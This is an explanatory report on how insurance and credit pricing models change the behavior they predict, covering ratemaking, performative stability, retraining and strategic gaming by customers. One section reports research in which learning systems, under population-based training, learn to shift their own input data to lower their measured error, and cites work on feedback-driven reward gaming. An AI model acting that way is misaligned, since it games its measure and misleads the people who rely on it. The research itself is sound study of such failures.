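# How insurance and credit pricing models change the behavior they predict

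## How insurers and lenders turn predictions into prices

Insurance and credit pricing models use statistics to estimate how likely a customer is to make a claim or to default (stop repaying a loan), and how much that would cost. An insurer uses the estimate to set a premium, and a lender uses it to decide whether to lend and to set the credit limit and interest rate. Charging each customer according to this estimate is called risk-based pricing.

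An insurer's or lender's prediction can change the behavior it predicts. A driver who pays more after an accident may drive more carefully, or may not report the next minor accident. A borrower who pays more interest has less money left for repayments. Insurers and lenders then fit their next models to these same customers' claims and defaults. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, meaning that the deployed model changes the data its owner later uses to judge it.

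### Building a premium

An insurer has to set its price before it knows its costs, so it starts from an estimate. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries (the specialists who price insurance), gives the example of an insurer with 2,000,000 exposures. An exposure is one unit of risk, such as a house insured for a year. Customers make 100,000 claims, a frequency of 5 percent. The claims cost $300 million in total, an average of $3,000 each, which actuaries call the severity. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the pure premium, $150 per exposure, which is the amount the insurer must collect just to pay claims.

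On top come the loadings for expenses and profit. Commissions usually run as a percentage of the premium itself, so the insurer divides rather than adds:

premium = (pure premium + fixed expenses per exposure) ÷ (1 − variable expense share − profit share)

If variable expenses are 30 percent of the premium, the profit target is 5 percent and there are no fixed expenses, the insurer divides the $150 by 0.65 to get a premium of about $231.

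Few customers pay exactly the average price. The insurer sets a base rate for a reference customer and multiplies it by a rating factor for each characteristic it prices, such as the driver's age or accident history. In another of Werner and Modlin's examples, the factor is 1.30 for the most expensive territory and 1.35 for a high amount of insurance, so a policy with both costs 1.755 times the base rate.

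Insurers need a statistical model to find the right factors, because comparing territories one at a time is misleading. In the same example, the true cost of insuring the cheapest territory is 0.63 times that of the reference territory. Dividing one average claim cost by the other gives 0.75, because 179 of the cheapest territory's 294 exposures carry high amounts of insurance. Insurers therefore estimate all the factors together. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) described the generalized linear model, a form of regression, as by far the most popular tool at the time. An insurer typically fits one model to the number of claims and another to their size. If the logarithm of the expected number of claims is a sum of effects, the expected number itself is a product of factors, which the insurer can list in a rating table.

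*Premium Foundations*, a chapter in an open actuarial textbook from OpenActTexts, calls a premium built up from costs in this way a technical price. The price an insurer charges can differ from the technical price because management may adjust it for marketing reasons, and because most US states require rates to be "not excessive, not inadequate, and not unfairly discriminatory."

### From credit score to approval, limit and interest rate

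A credit score condenses a person's borrowing record into one number. A higher score means a lower predicted risk of default. Lenders combine the score with other information, such as income, and it affects each stage of their decision. For *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collected figures from eight large card companies. In 2024, these companies approved 13 percent of applications for general purpose cards from people with subprime or deep subprime scores, the lowest tiers, compared with 57 percent for people with prime scores (660 to 719) and 84 percent for the top tier. Across the market, new cardholders in the top tier got credit limits of about $12,000, compared with about $2,500 for those with near-prime scores (620 to 659).

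New card accounts at the large banks carried an average interest rate of 30.0 percent for credit scores under 620 and 25.8 percent for scores of 760 and above, a smaller difference than one might expect. Predicted default is only one influence on a card's rate, which usually consists of a benchmark, the prime rate, plus a margin that the issuer chooses. The issuer bases the margin partly on creditworthiness, but the CFPB lists many other factors it may consider, including marketing costs, competition and how sensitive borrowers are to price. The gap in margins between the lowest and highest score bands shrank from 5.3 percentage points in 2014 to 4.2 in 2024, while margins rose in every band.

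US law restricts increases in the interest rate on an existing card balance, so the credit limit is easier to adjust later. Issuers can start a risky customer on a low limit and raise it once the customer has repaid reliably for a while. They can also cut the limit, which raises the share of it in use even if the cardholder borrows nothing more. That share commonly affects the cardholder's credit score.

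In mortgages, a published table sometimes converts the borrower's credit score into a price. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, charges them a one-off fee that depends on the score and on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. For a home-purchase loan that runs more than 15 years and covers between 75 and 80 percent of the home's value, Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) sets a basic fee of 0.375 percent at a score of 780 or more and 2.75 percent at 639 or less. On a $300,000 loan, those fees are $1,125 and $8,250. Because the fee changes only at set scores, the same loan costs the lender $1,125 more if the borrower's score is 739 rather than 740. For policy reasons, Fannie Mae waives these fees for first-time buyers whose income is at or below a ceiling tied to the local median.

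### Training on past customers, and retraining

To build either kind of model, a firm collects what it knew about each past customer at the start and what happened afterwards, then fits the model to predict the outcome from the starting information. According to OpenActTexts, insurers typically use three to seven years of claims to set the average premium, so that lucky and unlucky years even out. They replace the cost of rare catastrophes in those years with a long-run average.

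The model fits less well as the world changes, so the firm refits it to newer records. Bank supervisors encourage this. In April 2026, US bank regulators issued new guidance on developing, validating and monitoring models, described in *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance replaces a 2011 version and sets no enforceable standard. As the consultancy iason interprets it, monitoring has to detect worsening performance and lead to recalibration or redevelopment where necessary.

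Retraining, a natural remedy for stale data, works less well when the model itself made the data stale. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a firm trains and deploys a model, people respond, the firm retrains on their responses, and people respond to the new model. Actuaries correct for some of this. Werner and Modlin list rate changes and changes in the mix of customers among the reasons for restating old figures before using them. But restating an old premium at today's rates corrects only what the customer paid. The old records don't show how the same customer would have driven, or what they would have claimed, at today's price.

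### Four routes from a price to the next data

The price can change how much care people take. A homeowner installs a sump pump to get a discount, and the cellar floods less often. Insurers more often worry about the reverse, that someone with generous cover will take less care. Both are examples of moral hazard, which occurs when the terms of a contract change how much care people take before a loss or how they claim after one.

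The second route is through claims, and it is part of a wider one in which the price changes what people report. Many motor insurers raise the premium after a claim, so a driver who scrapes a bumper may pay for the repair and not report it. The insurer then has no record of the accident, and the next model counts the driver as having had none that year.

A price change can also alter the mix of risks among those who buy or stay, which is called adverse selection. For example, careful drivers may find cheaper quotes at renewal and leave, while careless drivers renew because they find nothing better. This can do damage even if nobody drives differently. Werner and Modlin give an example of two insurers that each start with 25,000 high-risk and 25,000 low-risk customers. A high-risk customer costs $230 a year and a low-risk customer costs $130. One insurer charges each group its cost, and the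 other charges everyone the average, $180. Each year, one customer in ten shops around and chooses the cheaper insurer.

After one round, the second insurer has 27,500 high-risk customers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and is $250,000 short. It raises its price to $185, the new average cost, which is still a bargain for high-risk customers and an even worse deal for low-risk ones. By the fifth year it has 35,238 high-risk customers and 14,762 low-risk ones, and charges $197.20. It is still losing money because each new price was right only for the customers it had when it calculated that price. Werner and Modlin point out that the actual speed of such a spiral depends on how many people compare prices and how much price alone influences their choice.

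Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that a lender that uses a model to decide which loans to approve may later have data only on those it approved. Nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

The last route is the burden of the price itself. Someone who borrows $10,000 over three years pays about $332 a month at 12 percent interest and about $392 at 24 percent. If a poor score puts the borrower on the higher rate, the extra $60 may cause a household on a tight budget to miss payments. Fybish and Susnjak use this as their opening example of a self-fulfilling prediction. In this report, a self-fulfilling default is one that happens because a bad score or a high price worsened the borrower's position. These defaults are hard to count because the lender's records don't show whether a borrower who defaulted at 24 percent would have repaid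 at 12. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could in principle deal with this effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They think it is harder to deal with customers who change their financial habits in response to the model.

### Gaming and improvement

Customers can respond to a pricing model by gaming it, which means changing the data that go into the model without changing the underlying risk, or by improving, which means changing the risk itself. A driver who reports 6,000 miles a year but drives 12,000 is gaming the model. A driver who has cut their mileage from 12,000 to 6,000 by taking the train to work has improved. The insurer cannot distinguish between the two when it quotes a price, and the difference shows up only in later claims.

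Actuaries have long had to distinguish between customers who misreport their risk and customers who reduce it. Werner and Modlin want a rating factor to be hard for customers to manipulate but also partly within their control. They acknowledge that these criteria may seem contradictory, and explain in a footnote that the first concerns false information, while the second concerns people who reduce their risk in response to the price. Some insurers have refused to price on annual mileage, even though it predicts claims, because they did not trust customers' own estimates and had no cheap way to check them. A device in the car that records mileage would remove most of the difficulty.

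People can game a pricing model without lying. A cardholder who pays off the balance the week before a mortgage application and runs it up again the week after has told nobody anything false, but if that moves the score from 739 to 740, the borrower saves money under Fannie Mae's table. A driver who pays for a bumper repair instead of filing a claim is also within the contract. The link between a feature and the outcome can survive when people actually improve, but gaming weakens it. Low reported mileage, for example, now covers both people who drive little and people who have learned what to write on the form.

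### Optimizing the wrong quantity

A model can avoid all of these problems and still serve its owner badly. Objective misspecification is a gap between the quantity a system optimizes and what its owner or society wants from it. In the standard lending example, a lender wants its loans repaid, but it trains a model to rank past borrowers by how likely they were to default because that is what it has data for.

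Suppose a borrower would default with a probability of 8 percent at the lower of the two interest rates above and 12 percent at the higher (the numbers are invented). A ranking model may correctly place this borrower among the riskiest tenth at either rate, but the ranking does not help the lender decide which rate to charge. If the model's estimate was 8 percent and the lender charges the higher rate, retraining will move the estimate up to 12. This reduces the model's performative risk, which is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces, but does not increase the number of loans repaid.

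Better statistics alone won't close a gap of this kind. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly says that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The phrase "owner or society" adds a complication because the two may want different things. A card issuer that sets its margin partly on how little its customers shop around may be getting exactly the result it wants, while a regulator may consider the same result a failure.

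### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show what must happen under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are realistic. For example, if one customer in ten switches insurers for price alone, an insurer that charges everyone the same price must end up with a worse pool of customers, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether one in ten is a realistic figure.

Randomized experiments provide the cleanest data on how prices affect behavior. If a lender assigns interest rates by lottery, a later difference in defaults comes from the rates and not from prior differences between the groups. But if borrowers see a high rate before they accept, some may turn it down, and those who remain may be worse risks. The comparison then mixes the effect of who accepts the loan with the effect of higher payments. To isolate the effect of the payments, the lender has to vary the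 rate after borrowers have accepted. Experiments also tend to be short, and too small for competitors to react to them.

Natural experiments use variation that someone else created for other reasons. For example, researchers can use the change in Fannie Mae's fees between credit scores of 739 and 740, because borrowers on either side of that cutoff should be nearly identical. The result applies to borrowers near the cutoff and assumes that they didn't manipulate their scores to land on a particular side. Gaming, which researchers can also study with this method, can therefore undermine the results.

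Records of a deployed system cover many people over long periods, with real stakes, but they make it hard to separate the ways a premium change can affect claims. When claims fall after a premium increase, customers may be taking more care or reporting fewer losses, or the riskiest customers may have left. Any of these could produce the same total. Evaluations of a new rule have some of the same trouble, and firms respond to the rule as well as customers. An evaluator with a good comparison group, such as a market the rule did not reach, can estimate the rule's net effect where it applied. That is often what a regulator most needs to know, even if the estimate doesn't show which responses produced the effect.

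## The mathematics of predictions that change their own data

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. If a small change in the published forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one forecast will come true when published. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

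A lending example with invented numbers shows where that point lies. A lender predicts that a share θ of a group of borrowers will default, and sets their interest rate accordingly. A higher rate makes more of them default:

actual default = 0.06 + 0.4 × θ

If the lender predicted no defaults and charged an interest rate to match, 6 percent of the group would default. Each extra percentage point of predicted default raises the interest rate enough to add 0.4 points of actual default. The forecast that comes true is 10 percent, because 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

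### The distribution map, stability and the optimum

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2020, extended this idea from a single public forecast to a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. It uses θ for all the model's parameters, such as the full set of rating factors in an insurer's tariff. Deploying the model θ produces data with the distribution D(θ). The function D, called the distribution map, assigns a distribution to every model the firm could deploy. It can describe changes in people's features, their outcomes, or both. In the lending example, the model has one parameter, and D(θ) describes a group of borrowers of whom a share 0.06 + 0.4θ default.

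The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one record z, which consists of a customer's features and outcome. In this notation, a model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), for records z drawn from D(θ)

The difficulty is that θ appears twice. Changing the model changes both the predictions and the records the firm will compare them with.

A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data produced by its own deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. The two are generally different, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to recognize. A lender can test for stability by deploying a model, collecting the results and retraining. To confirm an optimum,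 it would need to know how every other model would have performed if it had been deployed instead.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. In the example, a lender that predicts a 10 percent default rate and then sees one has forecast correctly. But its records don't show that a lower interest rate would have led to fewer defaults.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose the lender starts from old records in which 6 percent of borrowers defaulted. It predicts 0.06, and 8.4 percent default. It retrains, predicts 0.084, and 9.36 percent default. The next prediction is 0.0936, the one after that is about 0.0974, and the sequence approaches the stable point of 0.10. Each round reduces the gap between the prediction and 0.10 to 0.4 times its previous size.

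Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ / β

The symbol ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. Changing the parameters by some amount moves the data's distribution by at most ε times that amount. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the records or the parameters change. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss bends upwards on either side of its lowest point. A loss is "strongly convex" if γ is positive, as it is when the loss is shaped like a bowl, but any straight stretch in the loss makes γ zero.

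The proof tracks how one round of retraining changes the distance between two models. If the models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ, and when this ratio is below one, repeated retraining shrinks the distance toward zero. For squared error in the lending example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the ratio is 0.4, the factor by which the gap shrank each round.

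Retraining may not converge if any one of these conditions is missing. If each point of predicted default added 1.1 points of actual default instead of 0.4, the predictions would run 0.06, 0.126, 0.199 and keep rising until the lender expected everyone to default. Even when the feedback is weak, retraining can fail if the loss isn't curved. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss in which retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, because a slight change in the line's slope can move its lowest point from one end to the other.

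An abrupt change in the lender's response can also leave the model with no stable prediction. For example, a lender might offer a group a repayment holiday whenever it predicts a default rate of 8 percent or more. Suppose the group defaults at 4 percent with the holiday and 12 percent without it. A prediction of 12 percent triggers the holiday, so 4 percent default. The retrained model then predicts 4 percent, the lender withdraws the holiday, and default returns to 12 percent. Retraining on the latest data keeps alternating between the two predictions.

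When the ratio εβ/γ exceeds one, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even slightly above this threshold, computing an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to solve.

A firm can reach stability by choosing at random among the models it has trained over time, rather than using a single model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single alternative would have done better on the data the mixture produced, as long as the training method has "no regret". A method has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They make no assumption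 about how people respond. Retraining on the whole history of data, rather than on the latest round, often satisfies the no-regret condition. In the repayment-holiday example, if a lender averaged all its past data, its prediction would settle near the 8 percent cutoff, with the holiday switching on and off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) had already used random forecasts in the narrower case where predictions change outcomes but not features.

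The result is partly reassuring for insurers, because pooling several years of claims already moves them towards averaging. The randomness would be harder to accept, because a firm that drew a new model at random for each quote could charge two identical customers different prices, and a regulator might well call that unfair discrimination.

Events unrelated to pricing also change the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats each round's data as a mixture in which outside events, such as a recession, determine a share α and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. The outside share dampens the feedback, so the ratio that must stay below one becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ. But the stable point now moves and retraining lags behind it, which adds a loss that grows with the total distance the point travels. Retraining can therefore handle slow outside change but does badly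 when conditions swing unpredictably from one round to the next.

### The forecast with the lowest error

None of these results shows that the stable point is a good place to end up. In the lending example, count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and score each forecast by its squared error. If a share p of borrowers default, the average loss of a forecast θ is

(θ − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left-hand term is the forecast's error about the default rate. The other term is uncertainty that remains even when the lender knows the rate exactly, because it can't tell which borrowers will default. This uncertainty is largest when half of them default and zero when all or none do.

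At the stable point the forecast is right, so the left-hand term is zero and the loss is just the uncertainty, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the lender instead predicts that nobody will default, it charges a lower rate, and 6 percent default. The forecast is wrong by 6 percentage points, so the left-hand term rises to 0.0036, but the uncertainty falls to 0.0564. The total loss is 0.06, the lowest for any forecast between 0 and 1, so the performative optimum in this example is a forecast that the lender knows is false.

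Borrowers in this group benefit from the false forecast, but the same rule can hurt others. Suppose that in a riskier group, 40 percent would default even if the lender predicted zero, with the same 0.4 response. The stable point is about 67 percent, with a loss of 0.22. The optimum is to predict that everyone will default. The high interest rate then raises actual default to 80 percent, and the loss falls to 0.20. Minimizing performative risk made outcomes more uniform in both groups, which meant lowering default in the safer group and raising it in the riskier one.

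Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues proved this pattern in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) for a family of models that includes the lending example. When outcomes move in the same direction as predictions, minimizing performative risk biases the forecast towards the extremes, and the outcomes follow. This bias persists in the long run, whereas ordinary retraining, which ignores the feedback, ends up unbiased but with a higher loss. When outcomes move against predictions, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy, ordinary retraining shifts the average outcome more than performative risk minimization does. The models assume yes-or-no outcomes and a linear response to predictions, so they indicate the direction of these side effects but not their size in a real loan book.

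Perdomo and colleagues proved that when feedback is weak, stable models and optima lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is how fast the loss can change as the records change. In the lending example L is 1, so the limit is 0.4, or 40 percentage points of predicted default. The actual distances are 10 points for the safer group and 33 for the riskier one. A stable model and an optimum can therefore set very different prices even within this limit.

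Finding the optimum is also harder than finding a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues showed that performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss curves upwards and retraining converges. In the lending example, this happens if the response is stronger than 0.5, and the lowest-loss forecast is then always 0 or 100 percent. The methods that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review for finding an optimum mostly work by deploying varied models and observing the results. A lender using them would have to charge real customers experimental prices or rely on an assumed model of how customers respond.

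A lender probably would not want this optimum. If it predicts no defaults, it charges nothing to cover them and loses money on the 6 percent of borrowers who do default. The forecast has the lowest error only because squared error does not include revenue. This is a simple case of objective misspecification, and correcting for the feedback made it worse, because the lender that retrained naively ended up with a price that covered its losses.

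### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then PR(θ) is the sum of

- learning: the loss of θ on the data that φ produced
- steering: the change in the loss of θ when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ)

The split is true by definition, but it separates two ways a firm can get a low error. The firm can learn to predict people as they are now, or it can steer them into being easier to predict. Conventional machine learning deals only with the first.

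The lender's stable forecast for the safer group is 10 percent. If it predicted zero instead, its loss on current data, with 10 percent default, would rise from 0.09 to 0.10, so a lender that only learns would reject the change. Deploying the new forecast, however, would reduce default to 6 percent and the loss from 0.10 to 0.06, so all of the improvement would come from steering.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm is able to steer. For each action open to the firm, take the distance between each person's current data and the data that the person would have after that action, and average it over everyone. Performative power is this average for the action that moves people the most:

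P = maximum, over actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's current record and z_f(u) is the record that would follow action f. Suppose an interest-rate cap keeps our lender's forecasts between 0 and 20 percent, and moving the forecast from 10 percent to either limit changes the default rate by 4 percentage points. If no rate change causes some borrowers to default while preventing others from defaulting, the lender's power over default is 0.04.

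An outsider can estimate P without knowing the firm's goals or defining its market, since the effect of any single action sets a lower limit on P. P also limits how much a firm can gain by steering behavior. Under regularity conditions on the loss, an ordinary trained model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times P. A firm with no performative power can do no better than learn from current data, much as a small seller in a competitive market must accept the going price.

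Hardt and colleagues studied how competition affects this power using a simple model in which customers pay to change their features. In the model, a monopoly has the most power, and even more if it can tailor decisions to individuals. If two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services, neither has any power. Insurance and credit probably fall between these cases, because many customers rarely compare prices. The result also applies only to firms that use separate models. If every lender buys the same credit score, a borrower with a poor score cannot escape it by switching lenders, and the company that produces the score may have power that no single lender has.

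### Learners with an incentive to shift their own data

In the examples so far, somebody chose to minimize performative risk. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learning system could start influencing the data it predicts when nobody had chosen that goal. In their small test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the correct prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made it easier to predict.

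Learners under ordinary training almost never used the loophole, because each update depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often came to make the wrong prediction and benefit from the easier data that followed. The measure of error was the same in both cases, but the selection step favored long-term gains that no one had specified as a goal.

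The remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This worked in the small tests but failed in a simulated news service. There, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but it also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers who stayed. Only learners that were more than 60 percent accurate showed the extra shift.

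A pricing team that tries out several models and keeps the one with the lowest error runs a slower version of that selection. If one of the models drives away customers whose claims are hard to predict, its error falls and the team keeps it, perhaps without noticing why. This is an inference from a toy experiment by Krueger and colleagues, who did not study insurers or lenders. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work by Martin (2023), who argued that performativity combined with commercial incentives favors false positives. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2024), who found that feedback can lead generative models to optimize their measured goal in ways that cause harmful side effects, which accuracy tests don't detect.

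### Guarantees at the stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, studied how reliable a firm's prediction sets are once retraining has settled. A prediction set is a range of outcomes meant to contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90 percent. The standard method checks the ranges against past data, so its guarantee fails when deployment changes the data. Mahrous and Di Pietro measure this feedback by a sensitivity s, which equals ε for a single yes-or-no outcome. When s is below one, a firm can restore the guarantee by retraining towards the stable point and then checking the ranges against fresh data from there. The data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − s)², which is about 2.8 times the usual amount for the lending example's sensitivity of 0.4 and 100 times for 0.9.

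Feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the lender's baseline default rate is 6.6 percent, not 6 percent. The stable point is then 0.066/0.6, or 11 percent instead of 10, so an error of 0.6 percentage points grows to one point. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when the sensitivity is one or more, no method using a finite amount of data can guarantee both the chosen frequency and an informative range in every environment, though particular environments may still be manageable.

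Another test used a public credit-scoring dataset, with simulated borrowers who altered their features in response to the model. As the manipulation grew stronger, ranges based on the old data contained the true outcome well under the intended 90 percent of the time. The retrained ranges stayed close to 90 percent but became much wider. The test is more realistic than the theory alone because the borrowers' characteristics were real, but a formula determined their responses.

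*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) and *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also address a related problem, how to attach confidence intervals to estimates when the model affects the data. The second paper also covers several firms at once. All of these guarantees concern accuracy. In the lending example, a lender could have a valid interval around 10 percent default even though a cheaper loan would have kept more of its borrowers solvent.

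### Where real pricing breaks the assumptions

The basic framework assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the firm's first, and that the firm sees the full response before it retrains. But a real borrower who missed payments at last year's interest rate has a lower score this year, whatever the new model does. Defaults also take time to appear. If the results of each round of loans reach our lender one round late, its forecasts run 0.06, 0.06, 0.084, 0.084, 0.0936, and it takes twice as long to approach the same stable point. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to data that depend on the entire history of models, so dependence on past models doesn't rule out stability, but the simple convergence theorem no longer applies.

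Timing can change which forecast is best. Tsoy and colleagues consider firms that update their models faster than people can react, so each forecast is tested on data from before people respond. If such a firm cares only about the current round, its best forecast is unbiased, but it becomes biased again if the firm also cares about later rounds, because the current forecast affects later data.

Sharp cutoffs are common in pricing, as in Fannie Mae's fee table. Farina and Perdomo treat cutoff decisions as a typical case in which the data respond in jumps. Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending model suggests that the response depends on how many people are near the cutoff. If receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default by an amount λ, and the density of applicants around the cutoff is at most B, the sensitivity is λB. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a density of 1, so a λ of 0.1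 gives a sensitivity of 0.1. If applicants bunch at the cutoff until the density there is 5, the sensitivity rises to 0.5. Strategic classification, the study of people who alter their features to get a better decision, gives a reason to expect such bunching.

When firms compete, each firm's data depends on the other firms' models. A lender that raises its rates may see its default rate change because a rival cut prices in the same month. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) includes a game in which two banks learn lending rules while customers choose between them. The banks' strategies converge, but depending on the game's parameters, the banks may end up behaving alike, specializing in different rules, or mixing between rules. Adding more firms may make the outcome less stable, and *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*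 (2022) examines whether adding competing models can make a market's predictions chaotic. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee also holds for several firms, but it again applies to random mixtures of models, not to the single price list that a firm would normally publish.

A lender's most troublesome assumption may be that it sees a fair sample of D(θ), since it sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Suppose that after an unusually bad year our lender predicts 16 percent default for the safer group, and that it refuses anyone above 15 percent. If it lent to them anyway, 12.4 percent would default, and further retraining would bring the forecast down towards 10 percent. Because it refuses them, it collects no new records that would correct the forecast, and each retraining returns the same 16 percent.

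## The theory of gaming a score or a premium

A distribution map describes how people's data change with the model but not why. Strategic classification offers a reason: people change their data when the change is worth more to them than it costs. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described this as a game with two moves. The firm publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. A person with features x then chooses the features x′ that give the largest value of

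benefit of the decision f(x′) − cost of changing x into x′

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a credit score of 700 or more. The loan is worth $410 to each applicant, and each extra point on the score costs $20 in fees and effort without making the applicant any likelier to repay (the numbers are invented). If the lender publishes a cutoff of 700, everyone from 680 upwards gets in, because 20 points cost only $400. If it publishes 720, an applicant at 699 would need 21 points, which cost $420, and gives up. An applicant at 700 pays $400 and gets the loan, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which moving a cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

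Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted cutoff works for a broad class of costs, which they call separable. In the simplest case, each set of features has a cost, and changing one set into another costs the difference. Applicants who need to change will pick the lowest-cost features that the firm accepts, so the cost of those features alone determines who gets in. The firm can therefore replace any rule, however complicated, with a cutoff on the cost of acquiring an applicant's features, and only has to find that cutoff. Features that predict well but are easy to fake lose their influence. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, where the researchers had to assume the costs, this method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

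With other kinds of cost, the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to it is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* adds that even a rule that is only better than its close neighbors can be hard to find.

### The cost to honest applicants

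When the cutoff was 700, applicants with scores from 700 to 719 got their loans without doing anything. With a cutoff of 720, they have to spend between $20 and $400 to get the same loans, or $210 on average if their scores are evenly spread. The lender pays none of this, and the applicants get only the approval they already deserved.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average minimum amount that applicants who would repay must spend to be accepted. The paper assumes that applicants must spend more to look more creditworthy and nothing to look less so. Under that assumption, as the lender raises its cutoff from the level that would be best without gaming, its accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. Any cutoff that is more accurate than the original therefore also increases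 the burden on applicants who would repay.

Milli and colleagues argue that a firm should often choose a cutoff somewhere between the two extremes. They also suggest raising it gradually, because people need time to learn how a new rule works. If our lender moved to 720 before anyone had learned to add points, it would reject creditworthy people with scores of 705. Their result doesn't settle how strict a cutoff should be, because social burden leaves out any benefit that honest borrowers get from better accuracy, such as lower interest rates when the lender has fewer bad loans to cover. They illustrated the trade-off with 301,536 US credit scores, but had to assume what it takes to raise a score.

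A firm might prefer to keep its rule secret, as credit scoring companies often do. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because details leak and outsiders can work out much of a rule from the decisions it produces. Secrecy also favors insiders who know how the system works.

### When some people are better at gaming

Hardt and colleagues connect gaming with Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Their example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If schools used this number to select pupils, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

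In the lending example, however, the score was still a good measure after people began to game it. Adding a point was equally hard for everyone, so applicants stayed in the same order and the lender only had to move its cutoff. The problem is worse when people differ in how well they can game. Suppose Ana has a score of 700 and knows nothing about credit scoring, while Ben has a score of 680 and knows how to add 30 points easily. The lender sees 700 and 710, and no cutoff lets it accept Ana and reject Ben.

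In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik model people who differ both in their natural score, the one they would have without gaming, and in their ability to game. When little depends on the score, hardly anyone games it, so it mostly reflects the natural score. As the stakes rise, it reflects gaming ability more and the natural score less. A credit score that predicts well when only lenders use it could therefore become less informative if landlords and employers used it too.

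A firm can limit the damage by relying on the score less. Suppose a lender predicts natural scores by giving a weight w to each point of the observed score, with both measured from their averages. People add points in proportion to w, since that is what a point earns them. Their gaming ability is unrelated to their natural score, and if the lender took scores at face value, with w equal to 1, the added points would have twice the variance of the natural scores. The lender's squared error, as a share of the variance in natural scores, is then

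(1 − w)² + 2w⁴

The (1 − w)² term is the error from discounting real differences between people, and the 2w⁴ term is the error from gaming. Taking the score at face value (w = 1) gives a total error of 2, twice the error from ignoring it (w = 0). Repeated retraining settles at the performatively stable point, a weight of about 0.59 with an error of about 0.41. The lowest error, 0.375, comes at the performative optimum, a weight of 0.5.

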